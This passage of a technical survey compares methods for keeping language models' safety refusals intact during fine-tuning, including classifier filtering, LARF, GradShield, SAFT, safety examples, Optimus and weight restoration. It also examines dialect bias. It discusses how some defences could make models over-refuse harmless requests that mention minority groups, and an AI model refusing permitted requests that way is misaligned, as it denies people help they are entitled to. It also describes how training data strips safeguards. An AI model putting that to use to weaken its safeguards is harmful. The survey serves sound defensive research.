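The work can also be distressing, and belonging to a community doesn't qualify someone to judge every text. One annotator who reviewed posts containing the b-word didn't feel comfortable judging those that also contained slurs for groups the annotator didn't belong to. Of the 300 posts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs.

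Reviewing only flagged examples cannot catch the harmful ones that the filter misses. With Toxic-BERT at a threshold of 0.5, for example, reviewers would never see most of CB-Harmful. Because reviewers can restore harmless text that was flagged, a developer could lower the threshold and send them more examples. This would catch more harmful pairs, but the review would cost more.

### Language models as reviewers

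A language model can review far more text than people can, and a developer can give it the surrounding conversation. To test whether this works, Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a preceding and a following comment for many of the posts. These comments made the post part of a hostile discussion in some cases and a harmless one in others. Community members then rated the posts again in context.

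| Classifier | Accuracy, all posts | Accuracy, posts with context |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on community labels | 75.2% | 74.5% |

About 40% of the posts were toxic, so calling every post harmless would have been correct about 60% of the time. The language models were less than ten percentage points more accurate than that, and they did worse on posts with context. Training on community labels helped more than using a larger model. Training took about 30 minutes on two graphics processors, so the labels are the main expense.

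These language models are old, and current ones may use context better. The test was also limited because both the posts and the added comments were machine-written. Perspective's low accuracy came mostly from missed abuse, so the table gives little evidence of how much harmless text each reviewer would save.

Who wrote a slur is often the most useful context for recognising that it is reclaimed. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a system that tries to supply this context. A language model estimates from a tweet and its author's profile how likely the author is to be LGBTQ+, and a second model uses what it learns from these estimates to help recognise reclaimed slurs. Fine-tuning data usually has no author profiles. When it does, a developer using this method has to guess whether people are LGBTQ+ to decide whether to keep their messages, and many of those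 people might find the guessing worse than losing the messages.

### Warnings and rewriting instead of deletion

Arnett and colleagues built a filter that keeps nearly all the text, even the most toxic. They were preparing public-domain books and newspapers for pretraining, and there is too little of this material to delete freely. Their classifier, Celadon, scores each text from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The sum of the five scores determines how the filter treats the text.

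- Texts with a sum of up to 3 stay as they are, unless the whole 3 comes from one category.
- Texts with a sum of 4 to 6, or a 3 from a single category, stay in the data with a content warning.
- Texts with a sum of 7 or more go to a language model for rewriting.

Llama 3.1 writes the warnings and explains why the text might be harmful. It isn't given Celadon's scores, so it can also describe the text as harmless. For the most toxic texts, it tries to remove the toxicity while keeping the original style, and it leaves the text unchanged if it finds nothing wrong. If a text contains only abuse, Llama may write the opposite view instead.

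The team had Llama rate two million texts and trained the much smaller Celadon on about 640,000 of the rated texts. Celadon can score 100,000 texts in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours. To refine the instructions for Llama, the team compared Llama's ratings with human ratings of only 15 passages. The human raters disregarded slurs and offensive terms so that the classifier would detect prejudice rather than particular words. This might reduce false positives on reclaimed slurs, but the team did not test that.

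The cut-offs are so lenient that a text could get the top score for both racism and violence, a total of 6, and still receive only a warning. Arnett and colleagues chose these cut-offs to preserve historical material, and expect other developers to set their own.

They did not train a language model on the result, so nobody knows how the warnings or rewritten texts affect behaviour. In fine-tuning, a warning in front of a guide to fraud might do little good, because the model would still learn to write the guide. Celadon would probably not flag the guide anyway, since none of its categories covers fraud. Rewriting could also turn AAE into mainstream English, as Zhou and colleagues deliberately had GPT-3 do, and the dialect would be lost just as if the filter had deleted the text.

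### The closure of Perspective API

Filters that rely on Perspective will stop receiving scores after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. A developer who switches to a different classifier has to choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.7 can mean something different on the new one. Ideally, the developer would do this by checking removal rates on a labelled sample.

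Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including about 51,000 texts from Alpaca. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but the archive doesn't help with a company's own chat logs.

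Filters built on Perspective were hard to reproduce even before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so users often couldn't tell which one had scored their data. In a 2023 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The same filter would have deleted about twice as many of these prompts using the original scores as it would using the new ones.

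They also dispute the usual reading of the score as the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, far more than in most real data, so a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that seven in ten readers would object. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that isn't in its documentation. The responses in CB-Harmful average 374 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 characters, so about two thirds of a typical response would have gone unscored.

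The obvious replacements have weaknesses too. Detoxify learned from data that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect much of the same notion of toxicity as Perspective's. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name developers use to call it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that a developer can download and keep, but their results depend on a written policy in the prompt, and developers often fail to record that policy. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers. They also want developers who use a language model as a judge to publish the prompt and settings. They make these recommendations in a position paper and did not test any of the replacements.

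Hartmann and colleagues' most serious warning is against using one tool for several jobs. Researchers used Perspective to label data, filter it and then grade the models trained on it. If Perspective mistook harmless AAE for abuse, the filter deleted the AAE, and a model that then avoided AAE got a better grade. The same could happen with language models. A developer might have Llama 3.1 judge the training data, fine-tune another copy of Llama on what remains and measure the result with Llama Guard, which is also built on Llama. All three could make the same mistakes about a dialect, and the test results would still look fine. They therefore say that no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it, and they recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible.

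## Protecting safeguards without a toxicity score

Even a perfectly fair toxicity score would leave many examples that weaken safeguards in the data, because they contain nothing toxic. Several defences therefore ignore whether a text sounds toxic. Some score each example by its likely effect on the model and delete the most harmful ones. Others, instead of deleting examples, add safety examples, replace bad replies or repair the model after fine-tuning. The papers on these methods report no results by dialect or by the groups a text mentions, so we can judge the risk of uneven treatment only from how each method works.

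### LARF and the layer that governs refusal

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each passing its representation of the text to the next. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LARF, a method that scores examples by their representations at the layer that most influences refusal.

To find that layer, they used 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, for instance because they mention "killing" time. A cautious model refuses some of these by mistake. The team multiplied one layer's weights by 1 + α to strengthen it and by 1 − α to weaken it, and counted the refusals each time. The layer's sensitivity is

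k = max over α of (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α,

where α is 0.1 or 0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 13th layer had the highest value, at 310. That means a difference of 31 refusals at α = 0.1 or 62 at α = 0.2.

LARF then needs some examples of what to look for. The team took 100 harmful requests and paired each with an answer that complies and with a refusal. They averaged the representations of the compliant pairs to get r_unsafe, and those of the refusals to get r_safe. Each fine-tuning example z, with representation r_z at its last token, receives the score

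score(z) = cos(r_z, r_unsafe) − cos(r_z, r_safe).

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. A high score therefore means the example resembles compliance with a harmful request more than it resembles a refusal.

To test the ranking, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on different sets of 1,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench. The ASR was 3.5% before fine-tuning.

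| 1,000 examples | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest LARF scores | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Random | 18.5% | 51.0% |
| Worst by gradient matching | 12.5% | 50.5% |
| Highest LARF scores | 39.0% | 85.0% |

LARF clearly separated damaging examples from harmless ones in this test. Gradient matching, the method of He and colleagues, did no better than chance, although on the older Llama 3 it selected Alpaca examples that were almost as damaging as those LARF selected.

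Much of what LARF detects may be length and layout. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, 872 had answers written as a series of points, compared with about 276 in a typical thousand. Their answers averaged 349 tokens, while answers in the lowest-scoring examples averaged 48. The team did not compare LARF with a plain ranking by length, which would take almost no computation. Training on 1,000 long examples also amounts to more training than using 1,000 short ones, because the model has more text to learn from.

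Deleting the flagged examples helped much less than one might expect from the first test. The team took 10,000 examples of code, medical questions or mathematics, deleted the 2,000 with the highest LARF scores and fine-tuned on the rest. For comparison, they deleted 2,000 at random instead. They then measured the ASR on DirectHarm4, a collection of requests that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer. For Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on code, the ASR was 14.5% after random deletion and 10.25% after deletion by LARF, a difference of about 17 requests out of 400.

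Across nine combinations of three models and three datasets, LARF lowered the ASR by an average of 2.7 points. The largest reduction was 6 points, and there was no reduction for Llama 3.1 on mathematics. Task scores stayed within a point of the random baseline. In a test on medical questions with the much larger Llama 3 70B, the ASR fell only from 56.5% to 55.75%.

The two results are compatible because the first compares the extremes of the ranking, while the deletion test leaves 8,000 ordinary examples in the data, and ordinary examples also weaken safeguards. Keeping only the lowest-scoring examples seems to protect the model far better, but for Alpaca that meant discarding 98% of the data and keeping mostly very short answers. Li and colleagues accept that filtering alone can't fully prevent the damage and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

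LARF needs little compute for a method that uses the model itself. Scoring Alpaca took half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with three hours on four for gradient matching. Its main drawback is that a fixed quota of 20% deletes that share of any dataset, however harmless, while a Toxic-BERT filter with a threshold of 0.5 could delete at most 1.2% of Alpaca.

### GradShield and the first word of a refusal

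Hu and colleagues estimate an example's effect from gradients instead. Their method, GradShield, starts from the observation that a model with intact safeguards usually begins its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", and that a model without them tends to begin with "Sure". They define a safety score for the model as

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure"),

where a logit is the number a model gives to each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. They calculate S for the start of the reply to a harmful request. The harmfulness of a training example z is then roughly

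h(z) = ∇ℓ(z) · ∇S,

the dot product of the gradient of the training loss on z with the gradient of S. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to ∇ℓ(z). If the product is positive, that step lowers S and makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I".

The ideal measure would be how much safer the model would become if z were missing from the training data, but calculating that would take a separate fine-tuning run for every example. Hu and colleagues prove that, for small training steps, the ideal measure is close to the average of this product over the course of training. In practice they calculate the product only once, before training starts, using a single harmful request. To check whether one request was enough, they tried ten, and the score from one had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine.

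GradShield also sets its own threshold, in five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the data and test its safeguards. If the model passes, stop and delete nothing.
2. If it fails, calculate h for every example.
3. Fit the scores with one bell curve and with a mixture of two. If two curves fit much better, put the threshold at the top of the lower group. Otherwise, put it two standard deviations above the mean.
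4. Delete the examples above the threshold and fine-tune the original model again on the rest.
5. Lower the threshold if the model is still unsafe, or raise it if the model has become too poor at its task, and repeat.

GradShield had the best results of any filter in the comparison. With damaging examples mixed into the dialogue summaries, it left an ASR of 1% for LAT-Harmful, 6% for red-team conversations and 1% for obedient-agent examples. The better of the two content filters, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation model, left 7%, 11% and 29%. Summary quality was about the same with all three filters. GradShield also kept the ASR at or below 5% on four other tasks, where unfiltered training gave 96% to 99%. Accuracy on those tasks rose or fell by at most four points, which is within the noise for tests of 100 questions.

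The method needs more rounds of deletion when more of the data is harmful. With half the examples harmful, the attack success rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two. With 90% harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds.

Scoring adds 25% to a job with four training passes, but that figure excludes the repeated training. If the first model fails the safety test, the developer discards it after four passes, then needs one pass for scoring and nearly four more to train on the filtered data, for a total of almost nine passes instead of four. Llama Guard processes each example only once, with no gradients and no second training run.

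The safety test at the start could matter a great deal for harmless minority text, because GradShield deletes nothing from a dataset that would have done no damage. A toxicity filter would still delete any African American English (AAE) in that dataset that it mistook for abuse. If the test fails, though, GradShield's fallback threshold of two standard deviations removes about 2.3% of examples when their scores follow a bell curve, whether or not the removed examples caused the problem.

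Hu and colleagues don't report how many harmless examples the filter deleted. Their test data was also easy to separate, since a summary of a chat between friends has little in common with a guide to crime. Real customer conversations might be harder to separate. A harmless reply that begins with "Sure" could well get a high score, because training on it makes that word more likely. The team tested the opposite case, in which harmful answers began with "I can help with this," and the filter still reduced the ASR from 100% to 7%.

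### SAFT, SEAL and persona vectors

SAFT needs neither a safety test nor examples of refusals. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, assume that harmful examples stand out from the rest of the dataset. They subtract the average representation from every example's representation, find the direction v along which the examples vary most, and score each example by

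s = (representation · v)².

An example far from the centre in either direction gets a high score. The team used 100 labelled examples to choose the threshold.

Choi and colleagues tested SAFT on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, 30% of them harmful. Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 40.9% of test questions after training on all the pairs and to 29.6% after training on the pairs SAFT kept. Deleting the same number at random gave 37.5%, so most of the improvement came from SAFT's choice of which pairs to delete. Deleting exactly the pairs labelled harmful gave 32.0%, slightly worse than SAFT. They take this as a sign that SAFT also removes damaging pairs that were labelled harmless.

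SAFT also deletes a lot of harmless text. At the setting that detected harmful pairs best, it found 58.9% of them, and 54.0% of the pairs it flagged were harmful. That works out to finding about 530 of the 900 harmful pairs and wrongly flagging about 450 of the 2,100 harmless ones, or more than a fifth.

SEAL trains a separate ranking model to choose the data. The ranker weights the fine-tuning examples, and training adjusts those weights so that a model fine-tuned on the weighted data also does well on a set of safe reference examples. This takes a lot of compute, at six hours on eight GPUs for Alpaca. SEAL also worked poorly in other researchers' tests. When Li and colleagues deleted 2,000 of 10,000 examples by SEAL's ranking, the ASR was higher than after random deletion in four of nine cases and about the same on average. Hu and colleagues found that SEAL left the ASR at 98% with LAT-Harmful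 data. Both teams were comparing SEAL with their own methods, so they may not have found its best settings.

Developers can use persona vectors to screen training data for particular character traits before fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's representations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The developer runs the training text through the model and measures how far the resulting representations lie in that direction. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied this method to two kinds of training text that teach a model seven false facts, using eight traits and the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Only sycophancy distinguished the two kinds for every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations.

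The test compared whole sets of text, so it doesn't show how many individual examples a filter would delete or how much deleting them would lower the ASR. The researchers also point out that a screen for eight chosen traits can't flag data with a problem nobody anticipated. But a developer who wants to protect safeguards knows what to look for, and LARF's comparison of compliance with refusal is already close to a persona vector for that purpose.

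### Bias in the model's own representations

LARF, GradShield and SAFT use no human toxicity labels, so they avoid the errors of annotators who mistake AAE for abuse. But they rely on a language model's representations or gradients, and Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associate AAE with negative traits even when the content is the same. If those associations affect the scores, the filters could delete harmless AAE too often. This is only a possibility, and it is more likely for some methods than others.

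LARF's design offers some protection because both of its reference sets contain the same 100 requests. The subject of the requests should largely cancel out when LARF subtracts one similarity from the other, so a harmless answer about gay relationships shouldn't score highly just because some of the harmful requests concern sex or hatred. But the compliant answers discuss these subjects at greater length than the refusals do, so some of the association could remain. LARF's tendency to delete long lists may also spare everyday AAE by accident, because casual conversation seldom contains them.

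GradShield could treat dialects unequally even without prejudice about their speakers. Text that a model predicts poorly tends to produce larger gradients, and models often predict AAE less well than mainstream English. Larger gradients would spread the scores more widely in both directions. Suppose harmless text in both dialects has the same average score, but the scores for a small AAE group have 1.5 times the standard deviation. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean would then delete about 2.3% of the mainstream examples and 9.1% of the AAE ones. Some training algorithms rescale gradients, which would reduce the difference.

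SAFT seems the most exposed, because it deletes whatever is unusual in the dataset. In a harmless dataset where 5% of the examples are in AAE and dialect is the main difference between representations, it would delete the AAE examples first. If the two groups are a distance D apart, subtracting the average puts the AAE examples at 0.95D and the others at −0.05D. The filter squares these values to get the scores, so an AAE example scores 361 times as high as any other. The 100 labelled examples might expose the mistake, but only about five of them would be in AAE.

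All three risks are easy to check. A developer could take sentences that say the same thing in African American English and in mainstream English, put them into otherwise identical training examples, and compare how often the filter removes each version. The same test would work with pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name.

### Adding safety examples

The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for refusal. Mixing in safety examples supplies one, by adding

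Σ −log p(refusal | harmful request)

to the sum that training minimises. The model then has to keep refusing while it learns its new task, and the developer doesn't have to delete anything.

Hu and colleagues tested this by adding 100 safety examples to each of their mixtures. They also tested a variant that needs only 11 examples, each beginning with a secret prefix that the developer also puts before every user's message once the model is in use. A third defence, Safe LoRA, adjusts the fine-tuned LoRA weights to bring them closer to safe behaviour, without adding any examples.

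| Defence | ASR, LAT-Harmful | ASR, red-team conversations | ASR, obedient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| 11 safety examples with secret prefix | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |

The added safety examples worked very well against red-team conversations and obedient-agent examples, and they hardly changed summary quality. They did little against LAT-Harmful, probably because that data trains the model to answer the same kinds of request that the safety examples train it to refuse. This is less of a problem for a developer who has already removed openly harmful examples with a moderation model. The remaining threat comes mostly from data that looks harmless, and 100 safety examples reduced the damage from the obedient-agent set far more than either content filter did.

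The benefit isn't reliable, though. When Guo and colleagues trained a model aggressively on Alpaca, 256 safety examples failed to protect it.

Adding safety examples doesn't remove any community's text, but it could make the model refuse too much. If many of the harmful requests mention Muslims or gay people and every reply is a refusal, the model may learn to treat the mention itself as a reason to refuse. The developer, who chooses the examples, could also include harmless questions about the same groups with helpful answers. Hu and colleagues measured the attack success rate and summary quality, neither of which would reveal such refusals.

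### Optimus and replacement replies

Optimus keeps the toxicity classifier but changes what happens to the text it flags. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, designed it for chatbots whose training conversations may contain abuse that a classifier only partly detects. When the classifier flags a reply, the developer keeps the preceding conversation and replaces the reply. The replacement is either a stock apology or a friendly response that a language model writes for that conversation. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the altered data and then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), with the replacement as the better reply and the original as the worse one. For each flagged conversation x, this training maximises

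log σ( β log [π(new | x) / π_ref(new | x)] − β log [π(old | x) / π_ref(old | x)] ),

where π is the chatbot during training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the chatbot may move from the copy. The expression grows as the new reply becomes more likely and the old one less likely.

The team trained Llama-2 7B on 40,000 conversations, 30% of them offensive, and measured how often it gave toxic replies in toxic conversations. The rate was 50.8% with no defence and 8.8% after training on clean data alone. These are the rates with three different classifiers, one of which simply asks Llama-2 whether it would be safe to continue the conversation:

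| Classifier | Delete flagged pairs | Replace flagged replies | Replace, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| Perspective | 29.0% | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 38.0% | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Replacing flagged examples protected the chatbot much better than deleting them, even when the classifier made the same mistakes. Deletion only removes a bad example, while a replacement also shows the model how to respond to abuse. In one test, the process took 2.49 hours, not counting the time needed to write the replacements, compared with 1.22 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

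Cheruvu and colleagues describe Optimus as robust to biased classifiers, but by bias they mean that a classifier misses certain kinds of toxicity. In their tests, Perspective caught 84% of the replies that agreed with a toxic remark but only 20% of those that ignored a user's distress. To see how much of this bias Optimus could tolerate, they lowered the share caught to 15% for one kind of toxicity at a time. The chatbot's rate of toxic replies stayed close to the 13.1% of a model trained on clean data when the classifier missed most prejudiced opinions (13.6%) or most replies that ignored distress (9.8%). When it missed most replies that agreed with toxic remarks, the most common kind, the rate was 46%.

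None of this protects harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, and Optimus may treat such text worse than a simple filter would. A filter only deletes a friendly reply in AAE, while Optimus replaces it with one in Llama's usual style and then trains the chatbot to make the AAE reply less likely. If the classifier often flags conversations because the user writes in AAE, the chatbot may also learn to answer that dialect with the stock apology, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." But Optimus keeps the user's words in the data, so if the replacements are well written, the chatbot would still get practice in answering AAE speakers.

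Optimus also has a different goal from the other methods. Its team states that they did not aim to preserve the original model's safeguards, and they measured toxic replies instead of the ASR. The same technique could probably help with harmful requests if the developer used a moderation model to find compliant answers and replaced them with refusals, but the paper doesn't test this.

A rival defence, StarDSS, uses a moderation model to score each reply piece by piece during training, then reinforces the safe pieces and suppresses the unsafe ones. When Cheruvu and colleagues tested it on their harder dataset, the chatbot still gave toxic replies 54.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for Optimus with its own classifier. One of the three StarDSS runs failed altogether. Cheruvu and colleagues mainly blame the moderation model, which was poor at detecting these subtler kinds of toxicity.

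### Restoring the original weights

A developer can also repair a model's safeguards after fine-tuning has damaged them. Yang and colleagues' method copies a small number of weights from the original model back into the fine-tuned one. It needs both sets of weights and a list of harmful requests (they used 256), but not the training data.

The team runs the harmful requests through both models and averages the representations at a layer two thirds of the way up. Fine-tuning will have moved this average away from its original position. The aim is to bring it back, by minimising

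loss = −cos(average in the original model, average in the fine-tuned model).

For each weight, with fine-tuned value w_f and original value w, the gradient of this loss shows which way the weight should move. The weight is a candidate for restoration if

gradient × (w_f − w) > 0,

which means that moving toward the original value would reduce the loss. Of these candidates, the method restores the 0.2% with the largest gradients, then repeats the calculation for up to 20 rounds. At most about 4% of the model's weights therefore return to their original values. If the model's score on its task falls by more than 5% during a trial of five rounds, the method starts again and undoes a fifth of the restorations in each round, choosing the ones most likely to have hurt the task.

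Yang and colleagues applied this repair to all 125 models from their filtering experiments. The average ASR fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.9%. GPT-4o, the best content filter, had left an average ASR of 30.8%. For models trained only on harmful examples, the repair reduced the average ASR on another set of requests from 69.3% to 1.3%.

The repair was weaker for some models. Mistral 7B, which had poor safeguards to begin with, answered 35.5% of the requests on that second test before fine-tuning. After it was fine-tuned to detect toxic messages and then repaired, it still answered 47.3%.

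Simpler repairs reduce task performance more. One leaves the weights unchanged and pushes the representations back toward their original position each time the model is used. For one model, this lowered the attack success rate from 56.4% to 20.1%, but it also lowered the task score from 94.3 to 86.6. A modified version lowered the attack success rate to 3.4% and the task score to 74.3. Further training on refusals helped less than restoring weights.

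Weight restoration doesn't delete any text, but it could still affect how the model treats communities. In Gemma 2B, it raised the cosine similarity between the average representations of harmless and harmful prompts from 0.81 to 0.97. The team says this is why the repaired model refused some harmful requests that the original had answered. The same change could make it refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions that name a minority group. The published tests of general ability cover reasoning, mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, so they would not detect these mistaken refusals.

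The limit on lost task performance also applies to an average. If 5% of a company's test conversations are in AAE, the model could fail all of them and its overall score would fall by only about 5%. A developer would have to score those conversations separately to notice the failures.

### Comparison of the methods

The figures in this table come from different models, datasets and tests, so they show what each method achieved in its own setting and can't be used to rank the methods. For SAFT and Optimus, the percentages are the share of replies that were harmful or toxic.

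| Method | Access needed | Extra compute | Effect on ASR | Text lost | Tests by dialect or identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | Model weights | Half an hour on one GPU for Alpaca | Average fall of 2.7 points compared with random deletion | 20% of examples | None reported |
| GradShield | Model weights and a safety test | One pass to score, plus a second training run | 98% to 1% (LAT-Harmful) | None if the first model passes the test; otherwise not reported | None reported |
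| SAFT | Model weights and 100 labelled examples | One reading of the data | 40.9% to 29.6% harmful replies | About a third of examples, nearly half of them harmless | None reported |
| SEAL | Model weights and safe reference data | Six hours on eight GPUs for Alpaca | About the same as random deletion | 20% of examples | None reported |
| Persona vectors | Model weights | One reading of the data | No figure | No figure | None reported |
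| Safety examples | Control of the training data | 100 more examples | 98% to 93% (LAT-Harmful); 75% to 8% (obedient agent) | None | None reported |
| Optimus | Control of training and a toxicity classifier | About twice the training time | Not measured; 50.8% to 1.2% toxic replies | Flagged replies, but not the prompts | None reported |
| Weight restoration | Original and fine-tuned weights | Up to 20 rounds of gradient calculation | 33.25% to 1.74% | None | None reported |
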